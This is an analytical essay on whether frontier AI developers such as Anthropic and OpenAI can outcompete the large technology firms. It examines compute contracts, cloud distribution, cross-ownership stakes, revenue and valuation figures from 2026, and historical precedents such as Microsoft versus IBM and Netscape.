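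Most of these brands were consumer goods, and 13 years is longer than OpenAI has existed. Still, the AI market has behaved similarly so far. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as the clear market leader, and Anthropic was one of the smaller companies behind it. Three years later Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. This doesn't refute their forecast of a concentrated market, because a market with very few sellers can still change leaders.

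Of the advantages that Lieberman and Montgomery list, buying up scarce supplies seems the most relevant to AI. Anthropic's long contracts give it compute at much lower prices than a latecomer would pay for short-term rental. But the contracts are also a burden, since Anthropic must pay for much of this compute even if people stop wanting its models.

### Would a leader stop selling its best model?

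A developer with a clearly better model might keep it to itself and use it to compete with law firms, drug companies or software makers. This would be a direct route to grade 2. Vipra and Korinek worry about a milder version, in which the developer keeps selling its model but also enters its customers' markets.

As long as it can charge enough for its model, the developer has good reason to stay out of its customers' markets. Suppose the model would save the world's law firms $10 billion a year compared with the next best one. The developer could charge them almost $10 billion a year extra without having to find any legal clients. If it started its own law firm and won a tenth of the market, it would save only $1 billion a year in costs. It would also earn a law firm's ordinary profit, but it would need licences, a reputation and people to run the firm. It can also sell the same model to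 hospitals and banks.

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to thezvi, and more than 11,900 customers that spend at least $100,000 a year. It couldn't do all of those customers' work itself today. AGI would change this, because copies of the model could do most of the office work in a new company.

The developer also has more reason to enter other industries if it can't charge what its model is worth. Customers may refuse to pay for savings they haven't seen yet, and rivals may distill any model it sells. The developer might then earn more by using the model in its own businesses than by selling it.

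A developer that held back its new models would have to give up a lot of revenue first. If models under six months old also made up four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, they brought in about $13.6 billion. A developer that stopped releasing new models would lose more of this revenue each month as rivals improved. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, so it could afford to hold back a model for some months but not for years.

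A developer loses less revenue by withholding only its best model than by withholding all of them, as long as the second-best still sells. Anthropic did this when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners and kept selling its other models. But if rivals catch up within a few months, the second-best model soon faces stronger competitors, and withholding the best one becomes expensive.

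OpenAI has chosen to give up sales to Cursor, a popular programming tool that lets users choose between models from several developers. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX develops models that compete with OpenAI's, and OpenAI sells a programming tool, Codex, that competes with Cursor.

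If OpenAI's serving costs are similar to Anthropic's, it loses about $85 of margin for every $100 that Cursor would have paid. It could recover this only if Cursor's users switched to Codex to keep using its models. At the same price, nearly all of them would have to switch. If OpenAI earned $150 by selling them the same work directly, and serving them still cost $15, about 63 percent would have to switch.

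OpenAI may have other reasons to accept the loss. For example, SpaceX could have used Cursor to collect answers from OpenAI's models for distillation, and every sale to Cursor makes a rival's product more attractive. But OpenAI still sells its models to everyone else, so cutting off Cursor is much closer to refusing to supply a competitor than to leaving the market for AI models.

Cursor's users can choose Claude or SpaceX's own Grok models instead of OpenAI's, so many of them will probably stay with Cursor. If OpenAI's model had no equal, most of them would have to switch to Codex to keep using it, and cutting off a customer would then be a good way to take over its market.

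## What do the large firms own that a developer needs?

Even the developer of the best model may not keep the profit from it. Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, tried to explain why companies that invent something often earn little from it, while imitators, customers and suppliers do well. An invention makes money only in combination with what economists call complementary assets, such as factories, a sales force and repair services. If rivals can easily copy the invention, customers have several versions to choose from, and the profit goes to whoever owns the assets that are harder to copy.

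One of Teece's examples is the CT scanner, which takes X-ray images of slices of the body. The British company EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years and left the business within eight. Hospitals needed training and repairs, and EMI had little experience with either. General Electric already sold X-ray machines to hospitals and could offer both.

The argument applies only if rivals can soon imitate a developer's AI model. Rivals usually match the leading model within months, so the argument holds today, but a developer with a lead at grade 3 would have time to acquire whatever else it needed.

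A developer also doesn't have to own an asset if it can rent it cheaply. Teece returned to this choice between owning and renting in *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*. The rent depends on who has alternatives. Suppose a model is worth $100 to a customer. If three developers have equally good models and only one cloud company can deliver them, the developers undercut each other and the cloud company keeps most of the $100. If only one developer has a good model and three cloud companies can deliver it, the developer keeps most of the $100. Anthropic can sell through three large clouds, and each cloud can sell several developers' models, so both sides have alternatives.

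### Data centres and chips

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up the capital spending of the five firms that build most AI infrastructure. Four of them are large technology firms, and the fifth is the software and cloud company Oracle. The figures are in billions of dollars:

| Firm | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
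| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 |

Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, for example, and the firms don't all count leases the same way. But total spending was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, so AI probably accounts for most of the increase since then.

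The large firms are also building some of the new capacity for AI developers. Wachter and Wachter expect Amazon to spend $285 billion in 2027, partly because it has promised OpenAI two gigawatts of computing capacity and Anthropic five. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. So some of the spending that makes the large firms look unbeatable pays for data centres that their competitors will use.

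### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic has signed long contracts for this capacity. Tom's Hardware lists the terms given in the prospectus, including those for SpaceX's AI business:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
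| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach or for capacity not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The amounts for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are minimums. Mint's *Explained* points out that if Anthropic uses less of Amazon's cloud than it promised, it has to pay the difference. The SpaceX amount is a maximum. SpaceX, which develops rival models, can also cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose this capacity much faster than anyone could build a replacement.

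Anthropic's largest single arrangement is with the chip company Broadcom, for about $161.2 billion in equipment rent. The leases are for tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Broadcom helps Google design. Anthropic often depends on Google's technology even when it doesn't rent from Google's cloud.

Press reports give very different totals for all these contracts:

| Total | What it counts |
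|---|---|
| $417 billion | Agreements lasting one to 20 years, signed since the end of 2025 |
| $518 billion | Deals with six partners in an earlier draft of the prospectus |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus $125–150 billion for more TPUs, due in 2028–2031 |
| $782–807 billion | All the deals named in the October version, including ones that Anthropic can cancel |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total in November for purchase contracts and leases |

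The $417 billion figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* says Anthropic had signed these agreements by 31 December 2025. That is hard to believe, because Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments on that date at only about $55 billion, and its leases that had not yet begun came to about $50 billion.

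CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* lists the amounts in the draft that make up the second total, $518 billion: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $84.5 billion for SpaceX and about $20 billion for the chip maker AMD. The first four make up 80 percent of the total, the share that Anthropic called non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

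The total of about $800 billion also mixes minimums, maximums and estimates. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating it as a fixed debt.

The $895.4 billion is the best figure for what Anthropic has signed, although it too may include deals that Anthropic can end early. It is higher partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts, including a five-year, $125.2 billion lease. It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements without fixed prices, according to the National Law Review. With those, Anthropic might pay more than $1 trillion.

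The payments run until 2045. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that $69.8 billion is due in the year after 30 September 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The one-year figure is about a tenth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend on capital in 2026.

### Renting from competitors

Anthropic can't always buy the capacity it wants. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* reports that, according to a draft of the prospectus, Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply everything it needs.

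Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence through Anthropic Direct, a programme in which other companies provide the land, power and staff for data centres and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. In Teece's terms, it is moving partway from buying to making.

Someone still has to pay for the programme's chips. In one deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone lend $63 billion to a new company, which buys equipment from Broadcom and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has to cover part of the lenders' losses, up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. An analyst at the credit rating agency KBRA says TPUs are harder than Nvidia's chips to lease to someone else, because fewer customers can use them. Broadcom therefore has a strong reason to keep Anthropic in business.

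### Distribution, customer data and contracts

A developer also has to reach customers. Microsoft controls Windows and the most widely used office software, Google controls Android and the Chrome browser, and Apple controls the iPhone. Each can put its own AI assistant in front of people who weren't looking for one. In the 1990s Netscape had the leading web browser until Microsoft started giving its own away with Windows.

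This kind of access can be very expensive. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to remain the default search engine in Safari, according to documents from the US government's antitrust case. Google paid this even though it already had the best-known search engine in the world.

Companies often buy Claude through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Hindustan Times reports that such sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic's fees to its partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. This increase alone equals about 35 percent of the revenue through the three clouds, although some of the fees went to other partners.

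The cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices and terms, and they could steer customers towards their own models. They often store customers' files too. An assistant that can't read a company's email, contracts and sales records will be much less useful than one that can, even if its model is better. The customer usually owns this data and can let Claude read it, but Microsoft or Google can make that easier or harder.

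Microsoft has so far made it easier for Anthropic to reach office workers. tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* reported that in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to offer Claude to users of Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. Anthropic didn't have to build a word processor to reach them. But Microsoft still controls which models Copilot offers and can send work to a cheaper one.

A developer can build its own distribution if people want the product enough. ChatGPT became popular without being preinstalled, and programmers install Claude Code themselves. Slightly more than half of Anthropic's revenue still comes from outside the three clouds. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that over half of Anthropic's larger customers used both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications in the third quarter, up from about 30 percent at the end of 2025. Customers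 who use both would have more to replace if they left.

### When a supplier owns part of the developer

After the share sale, Amazon holds 14.7 percent of Anthropic and Google holds 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon would hold 23.8 percent if it converted all its notes into shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, values the two firms' stakes at more than $300 billion, based on the offering price of $83 a share.

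Amazon's 14.7 percent of Anthropic was worth about $158 billion at the offering price, and much of that was profit. Amazon put in $13 billion according to Mint and about $18 billion according to Hindustan Times. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon's notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on when it bought them.

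Suppose Anthropic's share price now doubles, partly because it wins customers from Amazon's own AI products. Amazon's shares in Anthropic gain another $158 billion, which is nearly 6 percent of Amazon's $2.79 trillion market value in mid-November. Amazon's owners gain overall unless the lost business reduces the value of the rest of the company by more than that. More generally, they gain as long as the rest of Amazon loses less than about 15 cents of value for each dollar that Anthropic gains, or about 24 cents if Amazon converts all its notes. Amazon also earns money from renting computers to Anthropic and reselling Claude.

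Amazon could therefore do very well if Anthropic reached grade 1 by selling things that Amazon never sold. Grade 2 is different because Amazon would still have good reason to defend its own business. If Anthropic took over a business worth $500 billion to Amazon and kept all of that value, Amazon would get back only about $74 billion through its present shares.

Amazon and Google can't use their shares in Anthropic to stop it from outcompeting them, because those shares carry no votes and Amazon has no board seat. According to Anthropic's registration statement, a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1 percent of the votes in most shareholder decisions, and a separate trust chooses a majority of the directors. The large firms have much more influence as suppliers.

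Google and six other suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares. Google and Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion each, and Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD, the memory maker Micron and an arm of TSMC agreed to buy the rest. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) quotes a venture investor who calls infrastructure companies the "biggest guaranteed winners". But a cloud company can lose a lot of money if it builds a data centre for a customer that then goes bankrupt, and it loses more if it also owns the customer's shares.

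### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has a similar position in OpenAI, with stronger rights to the technology. In late 2025, it owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used to depend on AGI. The terms announced in October 2025 required OpenAI to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue, and to sell software developers access to its models only through Microsoft's cloud, until an independent panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI. A declaration of AGI could therefore have been worth billions of dollars to OpenAI.

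The two companies changed this in April 2026. Under the new terms, OpenAI pays the revenue share until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of how far its technology advances. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but its licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell through other clouds.

If OpenAI declared in 2028 that it had built AGI, it would still owe Microsoft any payments left under the cap, and Microsoft would keep its shares and its licence. This makes grade 3 particularly hard for OpenAI to reach before 2032, because Microsoft has a contractual right to use OpenAI's models, which a rival would normally have to copy or steal.

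### Could AI labour rebuild these assets?

A developer with very capable AI might try to build its own versions of what the large firms own. Software looks like the easiest place to start. In July 2026 an AI-driven port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, covered more than 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, far more than a team of people could write in that time.

A port is an unusually easy case because it rewrites a program that already exists. The old version shows what the new one should do, and programmers can run the same tests on both. A developer that copied Microsoft's office software would have some of these advantages, but it would still have to persuade people to switch.

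The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent. Software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would now involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. Better models might help programmers finish more of what they start, but that alone would not get anyone to use the software, and a developer needs users to reach grade 2.

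Anthropic's own growth is also a reason for caution. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express, but the number of employees still grew by about 170 percent in a year. Revenue grew much faster, so the company earned more per employee without needing fewer of them.

Most of the large firms' assets combine work that AI could do with something else:

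| Asset | What cheap cognitive work could provide | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Code, tests and translation between programming languages | Users |
| Chips | Much of the design work | Factory capacity |
| Data centres | Plans, permit applications and more efficient use of the chips | Land, electricity, equipment and construction time |
| Distribution | Marketing, customer support and help with switching | Control over defaults on phones and computers |
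| Customer data | Sorting and converting files | Permission and technical access |
| Cash flow | Lower labour costs | Money for bills that fall due before sales arrive |

Of the assets in the table, data centres are the hardest for a developer to replicate. Anthropic warns of delays from permits, lawsuits and shortages of chips and equipment. An AI could write a permit application in minutes, but an electricity company might still need years to build the power line. Until robots can do most physical work, the developer also has to compete with Amazon and Google for builders and electricians.

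Cheap cognitive work could make the physical assets more valuable. Suppose a service costs $100 to provide, half for programmers and half for computers. If AI cuts the cost of programming to $1, computers account for 98 percent of the total cost. Anyone with access to a similar model can write the software, so competition pushes its price down, but the owner of the computers still has a scarce asset.

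The large firms' advantage in distribution is more vulnerable than their advantage in data centres. An AI that moved a company's files, rebuilt its spreadsheets and retrained its staff would remove some of Microsoft's protection against competitors. This would make grade 2 easier to reach, but also harder to keep, because the same AI could just as easily help Anthropic's customers move to Google.

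### Will investors pay for the rest?

If a developer has a clear lead, investors may give it the money to rent or build whatever AI can't provide. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of September 2026 and had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the company then received about $79.4 billion from its public share sale. It was also due $26 billion from its suppliers. The cash and investments, share sale and supplier money total about $237 billion, before any spending since September. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

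Lack of cash won't necessarily stop a leading developer from getting computers. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together would spend $237 billion in about four months at their forecast pace for 2026, but Anthropic doesn't have to outspend all of them. That sum is more than Amazon's forecast spending for the whole year, and more than half of what Anthropic has agreed to pay by the end of 2030.

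Disappointing growth would be more dangerous for Anthropic than for Alphabet, which can pay for data centres with money from advertising. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company that buys compute for tenfold yearly growth but grows only fivefold would go bankrupt. Wachter and Wachter think that the large firms also risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending.

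Some of Anthropic's financing would also become more expensive if it missed its revenue targets. It can issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom to help pay for its leases. Missing the targets would raise the interest rate on the notes from 9 to 13 percent and let Broadcom convert them into shares at 15 percent below the market price. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, but only as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity.

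## How have independent developers fared against the large firms?

Anthropic's revenue grew from about $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. OpenAI is also growing fast, but it loses far more money. Whether either company is beating the large technology firms depends on how much those firms earn and whether they have lost any business.

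### Revenue and profit

Rijo reports, citing the amended prospectus, that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, while an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. The loss includes the $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The quarterly accounts are unaudited.

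Anthropic's net losses were much larger: $66.3 billion in the second quarter and $23.3 billion in the third. In *Anthropic’s guide on how to lose $104bn by being worth too much*, Boran explains that $94.3 billion of the $104 billion lost over nine months came from revaluing convertible notes and related liabilities. The operating loss over the same period was only $1.26 billion.

Some of Amazon's notes, for example, convert into Anthropic shares at $5.05 each, so a $1,000 note entitles Amazon to 198 shares. At the offering price of $83, those shares are worth about $16,400. Anthropic borrowed $1,000 but has to record a debt of $16,400, and it reports the difference as a loss even though it will never pay that sum in cash. Its other shareholders lose instead, because they own a smaller part of the company once Amazon converts.

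Amazon's net profit includes gains in the value of its stake in Anthropic. That gain was about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon's net profit is therefore as misleading as Anthropic's net loss when comparing the two businesses.

OpenAI has not published accounts, so its figures come from the press. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* cites documents that The Wall Street Journal viewed. They put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, about 50 percent more than in the second quarter, and the operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives the same revenue, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter. On these figures, OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic lost about 3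 cents.

Reports of OpenAI's run rate are less consistent. In September the company told investors that its run rate was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Later that month Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). At $70 billion a year, OpenAI would have earned $5.8 billion of the quarter's $10 billion in September and $4.2 billion in July and August together, which is slightly less per month than in the second quarter. Unless the two reports count different things, $50 billion is more plausible.

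Anthropic counts the full price of cloud sales as revenue, but this explains only part of its lead over OpenAI. If 48 percent of its third-quarter revenue came through the three large clouds, as in the first half of the year, and the clouds kept as much as 35 percent of that, Anthropic would still have had about $14.1 billion left.

The large firms are much bigger than either developer. The table compares the developers' latest quarter with the same quarter of 2025 for four large firms, using the firms' own reports. This understates the gap, since all four large firms were growing by more than 10 percent a year at the time.

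| Company | Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI (press reports) | July–September 2026 | 10 | −10.9 |
| Alphabet | July–September 2025 | 102.3 | 31.2 |
| Amazon | July–September 2025 | 180.2 | 17.4 |
| Microsoft | July–September 2025 | 77.7 | 38.0 |
| Meta | July–September 2025 | 51.2 | 20.5 |

Even Meta, the smallest of the four, earned nearly twice as much revenue as Anthropic and OpenAI combined earned a year later. Neither developer has reached grade 1.

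### How soon could Anthropic pass Alphabet?

Alphabet's revenue grew by 16 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025. If it grew at the same rate over the next year, it reached about $119 billion in the third quarter of 2026, seven times Anthropic's revenue. The table shows when Anthropic would pass Alphabet if Alphabet's revenue grew by 4 percent a quarter after that.

| Anthropic's growth per quarter | Quarters needed | Date |
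|---|---|---|
| 45% | 6 | Early 2028 |
| 20% | 14 | Early 2030 |
| 12.5% | 25 | Late 2032 |

The first rate is close to Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026. The last is equivalent to 4 percent a month, Blodget's estimate for September.

These dates aren't forecasts, because Anthropic's growth rate isn't constant. If the growth rate halved every quarter from the third quarter's 47 percent, revenue would level off at about $26 billion a quarter, and Anthropic would never pass Alphabet. A successful new model could also raise growth again, as thezvi expects Claude Opus 5.5 to do in the fourth quarter.

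Anthropic would also need enough computing power to serve so many customers. Based on Mint's figures, Anthropic spent about 56 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If its revenue grew 45 percent a quarter for six quarters, it would reach $158 billion a quarter. At the same ratio, Anthropic would need $89 billion of compute in that quarter, more than its existing commitments for the full year after September 2026. Cheaper models could lower the ratio, but The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic earned less revenue per dollar of compute in the third quarter than in the second.

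Passing Alphabet in profit would take Anthropic even longer. Anthropic's operating margin was 8.4 percent in the second quarter, its profitable one. At that margin, it would need about $370 billion in quarterly revenue to match Alphabet's $31.2 billion profit in the third quarter of 2025.

### What investors think Anthropic is worth

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a May 2026 funding round. This put it above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had been worth $852 billion in March. By November, OpenAI was completing a new round at $1.25 trillion and had postponed its listing until 2027.

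Anthropic sold shares at $83 in its IPO, and they closed just above $97 on their first day of trading, 19 November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell to $73.85 on 25 November, then rose to a record $122.18 on 3 December (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*). At that price, Anthropic was worth about $1.63 trillion, or about $2.2 trillion counting the shares it may still have to issue. Both figures are below Amazon's value in mid-November.

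The price rose 65 percent from its low to its high in just over a week. Professional analysts' valuations differ by a similar amount. The Tech Portal cites Morningstar's fair value estimate of $92 a share and Melius Research's two-year target of $155.

Fortune (2026) calculated the profit that would justify such valuations. The average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, traded at about 34 times its past year's earnings and 25 times its expected earnings. At those ratios, a company worth $1.63 trillion should earn $48 billion to $65 billion a year. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026, so its shareholders are paying almost entirely for profits they expect later.

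### Have the large firms lost business?

If Anthropic and OpenAI had taken customers from the large firms, those firms' main businesses should have slowed down. By the end of 2025 they had sped up. The firms' own reports give the following growth in revenue compared with the same quarter a year before:

| Business | Last quarter of 2024 | Last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google search | 13% | 17% |
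| Google cloud | 30% | 48% |
| Amazon cloud | 19% | 24% |
| Microsoft Azure (cloud) | 31% | 39% |
| Meta (whole company) | 21% | 24% |

The large firms rent computers to AI developers and resell the developers' models, which helps explain their cloud growth. In 2025, 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*.

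Search is a better test, because people can ask ChatGPT a question instead of typing it into Google. OpenAI has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified in May 2025 that searches in Safari had fallen for the first time, and he blamed AI. Google replied that its total searches were still growing.

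Google could lose many searches without losing much revenue, because advertisers pay far more to reach someone looking for a nearby plumber than someone asking when the Roman Empire fell. If ChatGPT mostly takes questions like the one about Rome, Google keeps most of its search revenue. That revenue has grown, but it might have grown faster without ChatGPT, so the growth doesn't prove that Google has lost nothing.

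OpenAI began competing for questions that are valuable to advertisers in February 2026, when it introduced advertising in ChatGPT. In August the company said this business was heading towards $1 billion a year, while Google's advertising brought in about $74 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone. But OpenAI already has the users, and it could take a much larger share if it learned to sell advertising as well as Google does.

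The growth table stops at the end of 2025, and Anthropic earned most of its revenue after that. Share prices since then give some indication of investors' views. When Anthropic published its third-quarter results on 2 November 2026, Amazon's shares rose by 4 percent and Alphabet's by 2.1 percent, according to CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Other news may have contributed, but investors didn't seem to treat Anthropic's growth as a threat to its two biggest suppliers.

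Investors have been much more worried about smaller software and information companies. In early February 2026 Anthropic released an add-on that let Claude do routine legal work. A few days later, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell by about 16 percent in one day, and shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell by about 20 percent. Other software shares fell too. These companies hadn't yet lost many customers to Claude, so the falls reflected what investors feared would happen.

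If those fears come true, Anthropic will take markets from companies that sell specialised software. This would help it reach grade 1 but not grade 2. Microsoft has the most to fear among the large firms because it also sells software to office workers, usually at a fixed price per employee. If AI lets a company do the same work with half the staff, the company needs only half as many licences, even if it never replaces Microsoft's software with Anthropic's.

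### Google's fall and return

In 2022 Google had nearly everything that a leading AI developer needed. In 2017 its researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. It had its own AI chips, two of the best AI laboratories (Google Brain and DeepMind), the most popular search engine and very large profits. It also had a chatbot, LaMDA, but let only a limited number of people try it.

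OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February. Bard's first advertisement included a factual error by the chatbot about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason in 1962 why a successful company might be slow to launch such a product. Suppose search earns Google $100, and a chatbot would earn $120 but make search obsolete. Google would gain only $20 by launching it, while a newcomer with no search business could gain the full $120.

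Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that this changes once a newcomer is about to enter the market. If OpenAI launches a chatbot and Google does nothing, Google's income might fall from $100 to $30. If Google launches a better chatbot first, it would earn $120, so it would gain $90 by acting, compared with $20 if no rival were coming. An established company may therefore have little reason to launch a new product until a newcomer threatens to enter, but a very strong reason to do so then.

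Google responded much faster than it had innovated. It merged its two laboratories in April 2023 and released the first Gemini models in December. Arrow's argument probably doesn't fully explain the earlier delay, since Google also feared that a chatbot's mistakes would damage its reputation, and OpenAI had much less reputation to lose.

Google took three years to regain the lead, which it did in November 2025 when Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on Epoch AI's index than any earlier model. The lead didn't last. On 30 September 2026 Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, but initially limited access to it. About a month later, thezvi judged that Argon was almost certainly no match for Claude Opus 5.5, because people would have heard if it were. This is weak evidence because the model was still being evaluated.

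Google's assets didn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from building large businesses, but they let Google recover from an expensive mistake. Search revenue paid for the new models while Google was behind. An independent developer that fell behind for three years would probably lose its customers, and then the investors who pay for its compute.

### When entrants beat incumbents

Microsoft's rise at IBM's expense is the most encouraging precedent for an independent developer. In 1980 IBM, the world's largest computer company, wanted to bring out a personal computer quickly, so it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, then a small company. Microsoft kept the right to sell the system to others. Companies such as Compaq later built computers that could run the same programs, and they bought the system from Microsoft too. IBM had to compete with them on price, while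 Microsoft earned money on nearly every machine.

Microsoft passed IBM in market value in early 1993. IBM still had about 17 times as much revenue that year, and Microsoft's annual revenue didn't pass IBM's until 2015. A company can therefore overtake another in market value more than 20 years before it reaches grade 1.

Netscape had a similar chance against Microsoft and lost it. In 1995 most web users used Netscape's browser, and the company hoped that programs would one day run in the browser, so it would no longer matter whether a computer ran Windows. Microsoft responded by developing Internet Explorer, giving it away and including it with Windows. Microsoft could afford this because it earned its money from Windows, but Netscape had relied on selling its browser and couldn't match a price of zero for long. In late 1998 Netscape agreed to sell itself to the internet provider AOL.

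Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) offers a general explanation of why good companies lose to newcomers. Christensen studied the disk drive industry, where established firms repeatedly lost their position when smaller drives appeared. The new drives stored less, so the established firms' best customers didn't want them. The firms listened to these customers and kept improving the old drives. Newcomers sold the small drives to makers of smaller computers, improved them every year and eventually won over the original customers as well. Christensen called this disruptive innovation. The established firms usually won when it came to what he called sustaining innovations, which gave existing customers a better version of what they already wanted.

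Jill Lepore argued in *The New Yorker* in 2014 that Christensen had chosen and interpreted his cases to fit his theory. For example, the drive maker Seagate was late to adopt one of the smaller drives but remained among the industry's leaders for decades. In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of the examples Christensen and a co-author used. They found that only 9 percent matched all four main elements of the theory, one of which is that the established company could have responded but failed to. The theory is a poor basis for predicting that a particular newcomer will win, though the mechanism Christensen described may well be real.

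ChatGPT fits Christensen's theory of disruption fairly well. In 2022 it was less reliable than a search engine, had no advertising business and attracted people who wanted help with writing as much as people looking for facts. It then improved until it could answer many of the questions people used to ask Google. But Google noticed the threat within weeks, whereas the disk-drive makers Christensen studied reacted too late.

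Claude fits Christensen's theory much less well. Anthropic charges high prices to demanding customers, such as programmers at large companies, who want the best model available. In his terms, it mostly offers sustaining innovation to companies that already buy software and cloud services, and he expected established firms to win that kind of competition. Cheap open-weight models are more like the small disk drives. They are worse than Claude, but they cost much less and keep improving, so under the theory, Anthropic would be the established company at risk.

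Microsoft's history with IBM applies to AI in one important way. Anthropic sells Claude through three competing clouds, much as Microsoft sold its operating system to competing computer makers, so no single cloud company controls Anthropic's access to customers. But Microsoft had a protection that Anthropic lacks. A customer who left Microsoft's system had to give up the programs written for it, and programmers kept writing for the system that most customers had. A company that replaces Claude with Gemini may have to adjust its instructions and repeat its tests, but most of its software will still work.

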